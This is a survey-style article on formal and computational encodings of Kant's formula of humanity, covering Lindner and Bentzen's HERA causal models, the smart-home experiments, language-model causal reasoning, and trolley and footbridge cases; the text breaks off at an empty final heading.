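# Formal and computational encodings of Kant's formula of humanity

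## What the formula of humanity says and what an encoding must supply

The formula of humanity is a moral principle that the German philosopher Immanuel Kant (1724–1804) published in 1785. It forbids people to treat anyone, themselves included, merely as a means, and requires them always to treat everyone also as an end. Kant presented it as one of several statements of the categorical imperative, his name for the supreme principle of morality, which binds all rational beings regardless of what they want. The first statement he gives, the formula of universal law, permits people to act only on maxims that they can at the same time will as universal laws. A maxim is the principle a person acts on, which includes the act, its purpose and, on some accounts, the circumstances.

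Since 2017 a few researchers in machine ethics, the field that tries to build software able to reason about right and wrong, have encoded the formula of humanity. An encoding is a set of formal definitions from which a program can derive whether an action is permissible. Several words in Kant's formula take a good deal of work to define precisely enough for a program to use.

### The wording

Kant states the formula in *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (4:429 in the standard page numbering of his works). It commands us to use "humanity, as much in your own person as in the person of every other ...".

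Kant's term "humanity" refers to what gives rational beings in general their special status, not to the human species. Richard Dean, in *The Formula of Humanity as an End in Itself*, points out that Kant counted God among rational beings and thought there might be others on distant planets. Being biologically human is not enough; Dean's example is a patient in a permanent vegetative state, who lacks even minimal rationality. Some commentators take humanity to be the power to set ends for oneself, and others the capacity to act on moral principles. Dean defends a more demanding reading, on which only someone committed to acting morally is an end in herself. He admits that this sounds harsh on people of bad character but argues that the harsh consequences do not follow.

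For Kant, a means is whatever makes possible the action that produces the end. Using a person as a means need not wrong them. A passenger uses a taxi driver to get across town, and the driver uses the passenger to earn a fare. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Treating Persons as Means* adds that waiters use customers to get tips and professors use students to test their ideas. What the formula prohibits therefore depends on the word "merely", which Kant never defines.

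Even plain "using" is hard to define. A runner who enjoys a stranger's singing as she passes benefits from him without using him. An usher who shoves a spectator aside to catch a falling child does something to the spectator for the sake of an end, but she seems to treat the spectator as an obstacle rather than use her. The Stanford entry reports an account designed to handle such cases, on which someone uses another person if she intentionally does something to or with that person to realize an end, and also intends the person's presence or participation to contribute to it. Without the second condition, the usher would count as using the spectator.

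An encoding must also interpret "as an end". Most ends are things people set out to achieve, such as a trip to Egypt, which is Dean's example. A person is an end in another sense. Kant describes rational nature as an "objective end" that limits what people may do in pursuit of all their other ends. Dean infers that nobody has a duty to bring as many rational beings as possible into the world. Paul Formosa makes a related point in *Dignity and Respect*, that three persons do not have three times the dignity of one. The goals a modeller can list for an agent are consequences to bring about, and a person is not a consequence, so whoever writes an encoding has to decide which relation between the listed goals and a person amounts to treating that person as an end.

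The formula also requires more than avoiding mere use. Someone who expresses contempt for another person may not be using him, but on Kant's view still acts wrongly, because he fails to treat that person as an end in himself.

### Kant's four cases

Kant tries the formula on four cases that he had already put to the formula of universal law.

Kant considers a man in a miserable condition who is thinking of killing himself. Kant argues that the man would be using a person, himself, merely as a means to keep his condition bearable until the end of his life. A human being is not a thing, so the man may not dispose of the human being in his own person by maiming or killing him. Kant mentions two difficult related cases, amputating a limb to survive and risking one's life to preserve it, but leaves them to a fuller treatment of ethics.

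The argument is hard to follow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that, for Kant's duties to oneself in general, it is difficult to see how someone who breaks them treats herself merely as a means. Formosa reconstructs the argument by claiming that a person's rational capacities have incomparably higher worth than any end she merely happens to choose, so destroying them for comfort gives up something of higher worth for something of lower worth. By the same reasoning, a soldier may throw himself on a grenade to save his comrades, since their worth equals his own. Formosa also concedes that the prohibition may lapse where pain has already irreversibly ended someone's rational agency.

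Kant's second case, the false promise, has had far more influence, and much of the modern debate about mere use, including accounts based on consent, grows out of it. A man who needs money borrows it and promises to repay, knowing that he never will. He uses the lender merely as a means, because the lender "cannot possibly be in harmony" with this way of behaving toward him and so cannot contain in himself the end of the action. Thomas Kingsmill Abbott's older translation of Kant's *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* uses "assent" instead of "be in harmony". Kant thought that attacks on other people's freedom and property showed the same wrong more plainly.

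In the other two cases, nobody uses anyone. A man with a talent and a comfortable life prefers enjoyment to developing his gifts. Kant allows that this neglect may be compatible with preserving humanity as an end in itself, but says it does nothing to further that end. He relies on the idea that nature has ends for the humanity in us, among them greater perfection, and it is not obvious what a formal counterpart to that would look like. In the last case, a prosperous man sees others struggling. He neither takes from them nor envies them, but he won't help. Kant says humanity could survive if everyone behaved like this, but the agreement with humanity as an end would be only negative. If other people are ends in themselves, their ends must also be mine, as far as possible.

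Kant sorts his four examples by the kind of duty involved. Strict duties forbid definite acts, such as suicide and false promises. Wide duties, which he also calls meritorious, require a person to adopt an end, such as developing their talents or helping others, but leave latitude in how to serve it. Under the formula of universal law, maxims that violate strict duties cannot be thought as universal laws without contradiction, while those that violate wide duties can be thought but not willed as universal laws. Formosa proposes a matching split in the formula of humanity, in which the ban on using anyone merely as a means yields all and only the strict duties, and the demand to treat everyone as an end in themselves yields the wide ones. If he is right, an encoding that tests only for mere use will fail to condemn neglecting one's talents or refusing to help others, even if it correctly forbids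 false promises.

### What a program needs to know

Before a program can apply the formula, somebody has to answer these questions for it:

1. Who counts as a patient, that is, as a person whose treatment matters in the case? Kant's duties to oneself mean that the agent has to be included. The dispute over "humanity" comes back here, though a modeller can sidestep it by typing in a list of names.
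2. What is it to use someone? Affecting a person on the way to a goal is easy to compute but, as the usher shows, too broad. Intending a person's participation seems closer to the ordinary notion, and it requires a record of the agent's intentions.
3. What makes the use "mere"? Kant's remarks on the lender suggest that it is the lender's inability to agree, or to share the end. Another possibility is that use becomes mere when the agent's own ends leave the person out.
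4. What counts as the agent's end? The borrower may want the money for cancer research, an end the lender could happily share. His nearer end, to get the money and never pay it back, is the one Kant's argument needs. Two modellers can describe the same loan truthfully and list different goals.
5. What follows when an agent does use someone merely as a means? For Kant the act is wrong, without exception. A surgeon may not take the organs of one unwilling person to save five. Some philosophers doubt that mere use is always wrong, or suspect that it is sometimes only a bad attitude, but a program has to return a verdict.

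These questions reflect a deeper doubt about whether the formula can be applied by itself. Formosa distinguishes three views. Barbara Herman holds that treating someone as an end just is treating her as the moral law requires, and that the formula of universal law supplies those requirements. On her view, a program for the formula of humanity alone would have nothing to compute. Allen Wood holds that the formula needs extra premises about which acts express respect or disrespect, so an encoder would have to write those premises in by hand. Onora O'Neill thinks the formula works unaided, and Formosa agrees because Kant appears to derive all four duties directly from it. His argument is fair as an account of Kant's intentions, but a modeller who has to fill in the answers above case by case is, in practice, working much as Wood describes.

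One can write an encoding without settling any of this. Unlike an interpretation, an encoding may use definitions that Kant would not have recognized, but they must give a determinate answer in each case. In *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative*, Lindner and Bentzen (2018) describe their work as a "rational reconstruction" of what they take to be Kant's central ideas and write that they are not trying to come close to a correct interpretation. They want to show that their reading of Kant can be useful to machine ethics, and for that it has to be explicit enough to decide particular actions in particular situations.

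Lindner and Bentzen restate the formula as a conditional: if an agent treats anyone as a means, for good or ill and herself included, she must also treat that person as an end. They drop "merely" because using someone merely as a means is now just using them without also treating them as an end. The restatement is demanding. By their own account, a taxi passenger must have the driver's earning money among his goals. Their disclaimer protects them from the objection that Kant meant something else, but not from the objection that an ordinary taxi ride requires no such goal.

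### The less formal formula

Attempts to formalize the categorical imperative go back at least to 1976, when Moshe Kroy published a partial formalization of the formula of universal law and the formula of humanity in *Kant-Studien*. He did not implement it on a computer. According to Olson (2026), in *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, Kroy used the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka's possible-world semantics, in which the truth of a claim about what someone wills or ought to do depends on what holds in alternative states of the world. Olson concludes that the result amounts to a Golden Rule: don't do to others what you don't want done to yourself.

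In a footnote to his discussion of the false promise, Kant calls the Golden Rule trivial and gives three reasons why it cannot serve as the principle. It contains no duties to oneself, many people would gladly give up all help from others if that excused them from helping, and a convicted criminal could use it to argue against his judge. If Olson's description is accurate, Kroy formalized something that Kant had expressly distinguished from his own principle.

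Singh (2022), in *Automated Kantian Ethics*, takes the core of Kroy's version of the formula of universal law to be the idea that an act permissible for one person is permissible for everyone. Singh wrote that version into Isabelle, a program for constructing and checking proofs, and ran eight tests on it. It passed two, because it adds something to the underlying logic of obligation and its obligations hold for all people alike. But it lets obligations contradict one another, evaluates acts where Kant evaluates maxims, and cannot show that either false promising or murder is wrong. Singh did not test Kroy's version of the formula of humanity.

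In papers of 2005 and 2006, the philosopher Thomas Powers argued for a Kantian machine. He based it on the formula of universal law, reasoning that computers handle formal rules well, and sketched three ways of formalizing it without developing any in detail. Working definitions appeared first for the formula of humanity, in a 2017 logic program and in Lindner and Bentzen's 2018 causal models, which run in their Python library HERA. Singh and Olson then returned to the formula of universal law.

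That order is surprising, because the formula of humanity has long been considered less formal than the formula of universal law. This is partly because of what Kant says at 4:436. Every maxim, he writes, has a form, which is its universality, and a matter, which is an end. The formula of universal law deals with the form and the formula of humanity with the matter. He then advises anyone judging an action to follow the "strict method" and start from the universal formula, and recommends the others for bringing the moral law closer to intuition and feeling. Zachary Biondi, in *The Matter and Form of Kant's Moral Law*, reports that readers in the middle of the twentieth century typically took the formula of universal law to be the categorical imperative itself and the rest to be useful but inessential aids. Many scholars now reject this ranking. But when Kant set out actual duties in *The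 Metaphysics of Morals*, he based fifteen ethical duties on humanity as an end in itself and connected only one, beneficence, with universal law, according to an editor's note to the *Groundwork*.

The word "formal" also has two meanings here. Kant calls a principle formal if it sets aside people's particular ends. Logicians and programmers call a definition formal if it is exact enough to compute with, and a principle about ends can be formal in that sense. Lindner and Bentzen chose causal models because the formula of humanity concerns means and ends, which such models represent well.

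Olson objects more specifically that, because the formula of humanity is less formal, Lindner and Bentzen end up resting their moral verdicts on a subjective notion of affect, meaning who is affected by what, and whether for better or worse. This is true of their system, since the modeller writes the list of effects and nothing in the program checks it. Programs for the formula of universal law also have hand-written inputs, though. Olson's proof that a false promise is wrong assumes that people believe promises to repay only if nobody breaks them, and Olson grants that a murder described as destroying a collection of cells might come out permissible.

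## Modelling an action: causes, goals and affected persons

Lindner and Bentzen encode each case for their program as a Kantian causal agency model. This is a small causal model of the kind that the computer scientists Judea Pearl and Joseph Halpern developed, with extra entries for the agent's goals and the people the action affects. Everything in the model is either true or false, so it cannot represent probabilities or degrees of harm.

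Their introductory example is a person who presses a light switch in order to read a book. They give its equations in symbols and describe the goal and the effect on the reader in words. The whole model is a tuple, an ordered list of eight parts, (A, B, C, F, G, P, K, W):

| Part | What it holds | In the light-switch case |
|---|---|---|
| A | the actions open to the agent | press |
| B | background facts that the case takes as given | bulbBroken |
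| C | possible consequences | lightOn, canReadBook |
| F | an equation for each consequence | the two equations below |
| G | for each action, the consequences the agent does it for | press: canReadBook |
| P | the patients, including the agent | the reader |
| K | the affect relation: which actions and consequences affect which patient, and whether for better (+) or worse (−) | canReadBook affects the reader, + |
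| W | the situations to consider, each fixing the one action that happens and the background facts | press with a working bulb; press with a broken bulb |

### Working the light switch through

The example has two equations, in which ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not":

```
lightOn := press ∧ ¬bulbBroken
canReadBook := lightOn
```

These are structural equations, in which the right-hand side determines the left but not the reverse. Pressing the switch can turn on the light, but the light being on can't make anyone press the switch.

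If the reader presses the switch and the bulb works, press is true and bulbBroken is false, so lightOn and canReadBook are both true. She achieves her goal, which is good for her. If the bulb is broken, both consequences are false, but her goal is still to read, because G assigns goals to actions whether or not they succeed.

Lindner and Bentzen do not allow circular dependencies between variables. One variable depends on another if, for some setting of the remaining variables, flipping the second changes the first. Suppose Ann goes to a party exactly if Ben goes, and Ben goes exactly if Ann does. The equations hold whether both go or both stay at home, so they don't settle what happens. Without circles, the program can work in levels, first computing the consequences that depend only on actions and background facts, here lightOn, and then the ones that depend on those, here canReadBook.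 The ban is a drawback in ethics, where people often act in response to one another, because a modeller with a case like Ann and Ben's has to decide who acts first.

An intervention sets one or more variables directly, overriding their equations, and the program then recomputes every variable that depends on them. Lindner and Bentzen use interventions to define causation. A fact y is a but-for cause of a fact z if both hold in the given situation and z becomes false when an intervention makes y false.

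The test for whether pressing the switch causes the reader to be able to read starts with a working bulb and a pressed switch, then sets press to false. The first equation gives "false and not false", which is false, so the light is off. The second equation then makes canReadBook false, so pressing was a but-for cause. (The printed example initially sets press to false, which must be a slip, since the next line requires it to be true.) Another version of the paper by Lindner and Bentzen keeps press true and sets bulbBroken to true. The first equation gives "true and not true", so the light is off again and the intact bulb is also a but-for cause. Few people would mention the bulb if asked why the reader can read, but the test does not distinguish a cause from a mere condition.

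For Lindner and Bentzen, a consequence is a direct consequence of each of its but-for causes. The word "direct" is misleading, because any number of steps can come between cause and consequence. Being able to read is a direct consequence of pressing the light switch, even though the light comes on in between.

But-for causation fails when two causes are present and either would have been enough to produce the outcome. Lindner and Bentzen describe an agent who shoots a man already about to die of poison. If the man dies whenever he is shot or poisoned, he would still have died without the shot, and he would still have died without the poison, so the test counts neither as a cause of his death. Halpern's more refined definitions handle such cases, but Lindner and Bentzen leave them out because their own examples don't need them. A modeller using their system could still count the shooting against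 the shooter by recording in K that the shot itself affects the victim.

### What the modeller supplies

Anyone can check the equations by pressing the switch and seeing what happens. The affect relation K and the goal list G are harder to check, and they contain most of the moral content.

K is a list of entries, each naming an event, a patient and a sign. No rule derives these entries from the equations. The signs have no magnitude, so the loss of a limb and the loss of a coin are both recorded as a minus. Lindner and Bentzen define K's entries as concerning actions and consequences, but several of their worked cases also attach effects to something not happening, such as a person not surviving. The definition must be extended to cover negated facts, or those cases are not models at all. They also restrict the list to effects the agent knows about, and write that they have not used a reader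 as a means if she somehow feels affected by their paper.

The goal list has to be taken on trust just as much. The Kantian models grew out of those in *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots* (Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel, 2017), which consist of actions, consequences, equations, intentions and numerical utilities. The earlier models had no patients, so they could record that a death was bad but not whom it was bad for. They were stricter about intentions, however. An agent had to intend the action itself, could not intend both a thing and its opposite, and could intend only consequences that the action causally influences. The 2018 definition of goals includes none of these conditions, so a modeller can list world peace as the goal of pressing a light switch.

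Because G assigns each action a single set of goals, the same act done for two different reasons requires two models. This suits a Kantian theory, since a maxim includes the purpose. It also means the program cannot determine what somebody's purpose was.

### HERA and the smart home

Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel wrote the HERA (Hybrid Ethical Reasoning Agents) library to include several ethical principles. Before the Kantian rule, it included a utilitarian principle, which permits only the actions with the highest total utility, and the doctrine of double effect, which may permit harm as a side effect but not as an end or a means. They give three reasons for including more than one principle. More people are likely to accept a plan that several principles permit. If the principles conflict, a robot can hesitate and ask someone. And robots with different principles can have different personalities.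 They tried the library on a robot called IMMANUEL.

HERA is a model checker, a program that determines whether a logical formula is true in a given model. Each ethical principle is a formula, and an action is permissible if the formula is true in the situation where the agent performs it. The modeller writes the case in JSON, a plain-text format for structured data, with one field for each part of the tuple except W. Lindner and Bentzen's sample file describes a suicide. It lists one action, one consequence (that Bob is dead), one patient (Bob himself), the equation linking the action to the death, the effect of the action on Bob, and the death as his goal. A few lines of Python load the file, fix the situation by setting the action to true, and run three queries. The first returns True, meaning that Bob is treated as a means. The second returns False, meaning that he is not treated as an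 end. The third also returns False, meaning that the action violates the Kantian principle and is therefore impermissible.

The library has since moved to GitHub, with implementations in Python and the logic programming language Prolog. Slides for the University of Edinburgh's *Machine Ethics* include an exercise in which students use the library to encode Kant's suicide and false-promise cases.

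In *Moral Permissibility of Actions in Smart Home Systems*, Bentzen, Lindner and colleagues (2018) imagine HERA running a smart home shortly before Christmas. The mother has not wrapped her presents, and the child is making noise. A video game would keep the child quiet, but in the model, playing it is bad for the child. The system can turn on the game, turn on the game and remind the mother about the presents, or do nothing.

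The system acts differently under each of the three principles. Under the utilitarian principle, it turns on the game without reminding the mother, because she will then watch her favourite television show, which has a higher utility than wrapping. Under the Kantian principle, it turns on the game and reminds her, because the wrapping benefits the child. Under the doctrine of double effect, it does nothing, because the other two options use something bad for the child to get something good.

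These verdicts are less clear-cut than they look. The Kantian rule forbids using someone merely as a means. Doing nothing uses no one, so the rule would presumably permit it as well. The double-effect verdict seems to have been reached by elimination, since Lindner and colleagues had concluded a year earlier that their version of the doctrine does not apply to refraining. When the principles disagree, Bentzen and colleagues suggest letting a human decide or giving one ethical theory priority.

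*Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts* (Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues, 2021) puts HERA inside an agent called JUNO that revises its own model as circumstances change. At night, for example, being awake becomes bad for the residents in the model. JUNO can turn on lights, turn on a games console and evacuate the house. When the children are noisy, the utilitarian version turns on the console whether the parent wants to wrap presents or watch television, unless there is a fire. The Kantian version turns it on only for the wrapping. Turning it on uses the children's quiet to get the parent what she wants in both cases, but only the wrapped presents are also good for the children.

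The Kantian rule can only forbid actions, a weakness that became apparent when it was run continuously rather than on single cases. On an evening when the children are quiet, it gives no basis for choosing between turning on the lights and evacuating the house. Dennis and colleagues therefore had the utilitarian reasoner choose among the actions the Kantian one permitted, so utilitarian reasoning determines much of what the house does.

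They also found that users had trouble specifying the goals of each action. In JUNO, users instead give one list of goals for the whole system, and a consequence counts as a goal of an action if it is on that list and the action is a but-for cause of it. This restores a causal link between actions and goals, like the one the 2017 models required. But if wrapped presents are on the list, every action that happens to result in wrapped presents counts as done for their sake, whatever prompted it. This sacrifices a lot for convenience, because Kant's theory depends on the difference between a person's aims and the mere effects of her actions.

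Dennis and colleagues also used model checking to prove a safety property of both versions across every possible sequence of contexts: whenever the agent believes there is a fire, it will eventually try to evacuate the house. The proof covers the program with the entries they gave it, but does not show that those entries are right.

### Olson's objection

The television case supports Olson's complaint that verdicts reached in this way rest on a subjective notion of affect. The Kantian house refuses to turn on the console so that a parent can watch television, because the model does not list the parent's television as good for the children. Adding that entry, on the grounds that a rested parent is a kinder one, would remove the refusal without changing the equations or the Kantian rule. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their assumption is open to argument, and add that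 the nuances of good parenting are beside the point of their paper. That is fair for the paper, but the verdict depends on those nuances.

Somebody has to judge whether an evening of television is good for a child, and the best reply to Olson is that HERA at least makes this judgement explicit. It is written in one line of a file, where another person can find it, dispute it and change it to see what follows. Lindner and Bentzen take a similar attitude to a related question. They define two readings of "treated as a means" and leave the modeller to decide which is more useful. On the first, the person must be affected by something that brings about a goal. On the second, which is broader, it is enough that any direct consequence affects her. They don't say that the affect relation itself is also up to the modeller, but they hope their theory will help people discuss delicate cases by comparing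 what each side takes to be morally relevant.

This reply works well if HERA is a tool for discussion. It works much less well for automatic moral judgement in self-driving cars and care robots, which Lindner and Bentzen also want, because nobody will be reviewing the affect list when the machine acts. Olson has not rejected the approach, though, and plans to explore causal agency models in future work.

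An explicit list is also more useful if the program shows which entries a verdict depended on. *Extracting Reasons for Moral Judgments Under Various Ethical Principles* (Lindner and Möllney, 2019) adds a way to do this. It demonstrates the method not on the Kantian rule but on two simpler principles, one that forbids acts that are bad in themselves and one that forbids causing any bad consequence (do no harm).

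Their example is a runaway trolley with one person on each track. If the agent refrains from pulling the lever, person 1 dies, and if she pulls it, person 2 dies. The do-no-harm principle permits refraining, because in their models refraining never causes anything. The program then finds two kinds of reasons for the verdict. A sufficient reason is a smallest set of facts that guarantees the verdict whatever else is true. For refraining, one such set is that it causes neither the death of person 1 nor the survival of person 2. A necessary reason is a smallest condition without which the verdict would change, and here one is that refraining does not cause person 1's death. Sufficient and necessary reasons correspond respectively to the prime implicants and prime implicates of the formula that states the principle, which existing algorithms can find. The most natural explanations come from necessary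 reasons that are also part of a sufficient one. In this example, the program can output the explanation that refraining is permissible because it does not cause the death of person 1.

The method can't give the natural kind of explanation if pulling the lever kills two people, because each death is enough by itself to make the act impermissible, so neither is necessary for the verdict. The search can also be slow. Even for this tiny case, explaining a verdict under the doctrine of double effect took several minutes on an ordinary desktop computer.

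The method only partly answers Olson. The program can output that pulling the lever is wrong because it causes the death of person 2 and that death is bad. It can't explain why the death is bad, because somebody entered that value by hand. Lindner and Möllney make a related point about their other principle, which permits pulling the lever only because they modelled the pull as neutral in itself. They note that a modeller who sees no difference between pulling the lever and killing the person could mark the pull as bad and get the opposite verdict. On their view, a moral judgement always depends on how someone conceives the situation as well as on a principle.

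### Language models as modellers

Every model so far was written by hand. Researchers have begun to give similar work to language models, though for purposes other than applying Kant.

*Synergizing Large Language Models and Theory for Human-like Causal Reasoning* (Zhang, Cong and colleagues, 2025) presents HCR-Reasoner, a system that answers questions about who or what caused an outcome in a short story. In one story Janet, whose job is to oil a factory's machines, forgets one of them. Kate from human resources notices and doesn't oil it either, and the machine breaks down. The accepted answer, which comes from experiments with people, is that Kate's not oiling the machine caused the breakdown. In HCR-Reasoner, a language model lists the events in the story and judges for each one whether it was necessary or sufficient for the outcome, whether it broke a norm and whether someone did it knowingly.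 A fixed algorithm then turns those judgements into a yes or a no.

They tested it on 1,093 stories, most of them rewritten by GPT-4o from a much smaller set with human answers. The seven language models picked out the right events 91 to 97 percent of the time. The final answers were right in 65 to 72 percent of cases, against 59 to 65 percent when the same models answered the question directly. Four people who tried a sample of 100 stories averaged 66 percent. That is low partly because the benchmark treats even a narrow majority of human answers as correct, so anyone who sides with a large minority is marked wrong.

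The results favour dividing the work as HERA does, so that one part describes the case and a fixed rule judges it. GPT-4o scored about 59 percent when it answered directly, about 58 percent when it first listed the events and judged their features, and 68 percent when the fixed algorithm then drew the conclusion. These are older models, and newer ones would probably do better on all the measures. The source of the errors may be a more lasting result. Identifying the events was nearly solved, and Zhang and colleagues trace the differences in performance to the judgements about cause, norm and intention. GPT-4 had the best final score, but it seemed to take a shortcut by relying on a feature that was supposed to play only a minor part.

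HCR-Reasoner has the language model judge directly whether one event caused another. It writes no structural equations, so nobody can check the answer by intervening on a model, as with the light switch. For intention, the language model judges whether someone knowingly did something with a foreseeable bad outcome. This doesn't determine G, because a person can foresee an outcome without aiming at it. The language model also isn't asked who is affected, so the results don't show how well a language model would fill in the list that Olson distrusts.

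*Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) leaves more of the moral judgement to a language model. Gemma-4 31B reads a passage of text, picks out the moral dilemmas and writes each one as constraints for Z3, a program that determines whether a set of logical statements can all be true together. The model declares the facts of the story and the moral facts as true-or-false variables, then adds one or more statements for each of the two competing duties. Z3 can establish that the two duties contradict each other, but not that the story imposes either of them. The contradiction is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the prompt tells the model to make the duties mutually exclusive whenever possible.

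## Treated as a means: two causal definitions

Once a modeller has written down the equations, the goals and the affect relation for a case, a program can work out whom the agent uses. The rule for this is one of the two readings that Lindner and Bentzen leave the modeller to choose between. In the formulas below, a is the agent's action, p is a patient, v can be any action or consequence in the model, ⇝ means "is a but-for cause of" and ▷ means "affects, for better or worse". The agent treats p as a means if:

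```
Reading 1:  for some v and some goal g:   a ⇝ v,   v ▷ p,   v ⇝ g
Reading 2:  for some v:                   a ⇝ v,   v ▷ p
```

Under Reading 1, an agent uses a person as a means if her action brings about something that affects the person and that also brings about one of her goals. Reading 2 drops the second condition, so an agent who uses someone under Reading 1 also uses them under Reading 2. If her action affects a person only through a side effect, which is neither a goal nor a cause of one, she uses that person under Reading 2 but not under Reading 1.

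Lindner and Bentzen think Reading 1 is probably closer to what people ordinarily mean by treating someone as a means. Reading 2 is closer to what some people expect of a Kantian ethics, namely that an agent must consider everyone her action affects. Under either definition, an agent treats someone as a means only if she knowingly affects them.

Knowing that an action will affect someone is very different from using that person. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on treating persons as means, a pilot bombs enemy soldiers and foresees that bystanders will be hurt. On one account in that entry, he doesn't use the bystanders, because he doesn't intentionally do anything to them. Under Reading 2, he does. The word "treat" makes this result seem more plausible than it is. Kleingeld (2020), in *A Kantian Solution to the Trolley Problem*, points out that Kant's usual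 verb means "use" and that influential English translations introduced the broader "treat". Reading 2 makes more sense as a demand for consideration than as an account of use.

Both definitions rely on every fact that holds being a but-for cause of itself, since removing a fact as the cause also removes it as the effect. The explanation program that Lindner and Möllney added to HERA enforces this by rejecting any candidate solution in which something fails to cause itself. The suicide model also requires it. The only entry in its affect relation concerns the act of suicide, so Bob treats himself as a means only because the act causes itself as well as his death.

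### The lever

Foot (1967), in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, imagined the driver of a runaway tram who can steer it onto either of two tracks. Five men are working on one and one man on the other. Thomson (1985), in *The Trolley Problem*, gave the choice to a bystander at a switch, who would merely let the five die if she did nothing. Lindner and Bentzen model a version with a lever, in which person 6 is alone on the second track:

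```
survive1 := pull        (likewise survive2 to survive5)
survive6 := ¬pull
```

The goals of pulling are the survival of persons 1 to 5. Under the affect relation, surviving is good for each of the six persons and not surviving is bad.

When the agent pulls the lever, person 6 dies. The pull is a but-for cause of his death, because he survives if an intervention sets pull to false. So the first two conditions hold, and under Reading 2 the agent uses him. Reading 1 also requires his death to be a but-for cause of a goal. To test that, the program sets survive6 to true and leaves the lever pulled. The equations for the other five mention only the pull, so they still survive. His death contributes nothing to the rescue, and under Reading 1 the agent doesn't use him. (These results depend on extending the definitions to negated facts such as ¬survive6. Without that, the agent doesn't use person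 6 under either reading.)

In the conference version of the paper, Lindner and Bentzen conclude that pulling is permissible under Reading 1, because the agent isn't using person 6 and so may leave him out of her goals. Under Reading 2 it is impermissible, because she uses him and none of her goals benefits him. Most people agree that pulling is permissible. Others disagree, including Thomson, who in 2008 gave up her earlier view and argued that the bystander may not turn the trolley.

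Oddly, Reading 1 implies that the agent uses each of the five people on the other track as a means to that person's own survival. Pulling causes person 1, for example, to survive, surviving affects person 1, and surviving causes itself, which is a goal. This is harmless here, since anyone the goals benefit also counts as an end. Counting an event as a cause of itself also helps with a killer who wants someone dead and has no further purpose. Otherwise the death would bring about no goal, and under Reading 1 the killer wouldn't be using his victim.

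### Where the modeller records the harm

Suppose a second modeller keeps the equations and goals but lists person 6 as harmed by the pull instead of by his death. Now v can be the pull, which is a but-for cause of itself, affects person 6, and is a but-for cause of the five surviving. Under Reading 1 the agent uses him, so she may no longer pull the lever. More generally, whenever an action succeeds, the agent uses everyone whom the modeller lists as affected by the action itself.

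Sarmiento, Inoue and colleagues (2022), in *Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics*, give a reason to prefer the first model. They criticize earlier programs that made killing someone a built-in effect of pulling the lever, because this equates pulling a lever with shooting a person. In their view, the action should affect the trolley's movement, and the program should infer the deaths from that movement.

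This is good advice for trolley cases, but Lindner and Bentzen can't follow it in every case. In their own models, borrowing the money is bad for the lender and amputating the leg is bad for Bob, whatever follows. They give no rule for when an action affects someone directly. A plausible rule is that it does if the action would still matter to that person even if nothing else resulted from it. By this rule, taking someone's money affects them directly but pulling a lever doesn't, since pulling a disconnected lever harms nobody.

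That rule handles the lever case but fails for the usher who shoves a spectator aside to catch a falling child. The shove would matter to the spectator even if the usher then missed the child, and it is a but-for cause of the catch, so under Reading 1 she uses the spectator. Recording the effect against the spectator's being out of the way, instead of against the shove, gives the same result, because his being out of the way is also a but-for cause of reaching the child. The but-for test does not distinguish clearing someone out of the way from making use of him, since the goal depends on both.

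### The footbridge and the problem of closeness

In Thomson's footbridge case, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a heavy man off a bridge into its path. His body stops it and he dies. Most people who would pull the lever think it wrong to push him. Lindner and Bentzen don't model this case, but it takes three equations:

```
blocked  := push
manDead  := blocked
fiveLive := blocked
```

The goal of pushing is fiveLive. Suppose the modeller records only that the man's death is bad for him. The push causes his death. To test whether his death causes the rescue, the program sets manDead to false and leaves the push in place. His body still blocks the trolley and the five still live, so under Reading 1 the agent doesn't use him, and the footbridge case gets the same result as the lever case. If the modeller instead records that having his body block the trolley is bad for him, the agent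 does use him, because the push causes the blocking, the blocking affects him, and without it the five die.

The lever case can have a variable for the collision as well, set to true by the pull. The five don't depend on it, since the trolley has already left their track. Under Reading 1, the results for the lone person in the two cases are:

| Event recorded as bad for the lone person | Lever | Footbridge |
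|---|---|---|
| The agent's action | uses him | uses him |
| The trolley hitting him | doesn't use him | uses him |
| His death | doesn't use him | doesn't use him |

Only the middle row reproduces the common judgement that the two cases differ. A modeller who started with either of the other two rows, which both look natural, would conclude that Reading 1 can't tell the cases apart.

Philosophers know this difficulty as the problem of closeness. It arises for the doctrine of double effect, which needs a way to tell whether a harm is a means or a side effect. Foot gives the example of potholers trapped by rising water behind a fat man who is stuck in the mouth of the cave. They have a stick of dynamite, and they might argue that they want only to blast him out of the opening and merely foresee that he will die. Foot thinks this argument is ridiculous and that anyone who believes in the doctrine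 would reject it, but she adds that believers would have trouble saying where to draw the line.

The pusher on the footbridge can make the same excuse. In an online exchange with Pogge (2012), Maitzen imagines him replying that he intended only that the man stop the trolley, and foresaw the harm as a side effect. Stuchlik's *The Closeness Problem* (2021) explains that such excuses are easy to find because intentions can be so fine-grained that an agent need hardly ever intend harm. It is also very hard to state a criterion for which harms are too close to the agent's means to count as incidental. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* reports that no clear resolution has emerged.

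Variables in a causal model can divide an event as finely as intentions can. The pusher's excuse works under Reading 1 because the model has one variable for the blocking and another for the death. One of Foot's replies to such excuses is that an event wanted under one description and unwanted under another is still one event. Applying this reply to the model means merging the two variables. If a single variable, crushed, replaces both blocked and manDead, the survival of the five depends on it, and the agent uses the man. But the formalism has no rule for when to merge variables. A modeller could also merge the trolley's turning with the death of person 6, and then the agent at the lever would use person 6 too.

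The best argument for the middle row comes from Warren Quinn, whose proposal the encyclopedia entry describes. Quinn asks whether the agent deliberately involves the victim in something in order to further her purpose through that involvement, and whether the involvement harms him. The harm itself needn't be useful to her. On this view, the modeller should find the event in which the agent involves the person and record it as affecting him, even if his death is a later, separate event. Quinn's test would settle the footbridge case, but the modeller would have to apply it before running the program. An entry in what looks like a list of effects would then depend on a judgement about what the agent is deliberately doing.

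### The loop

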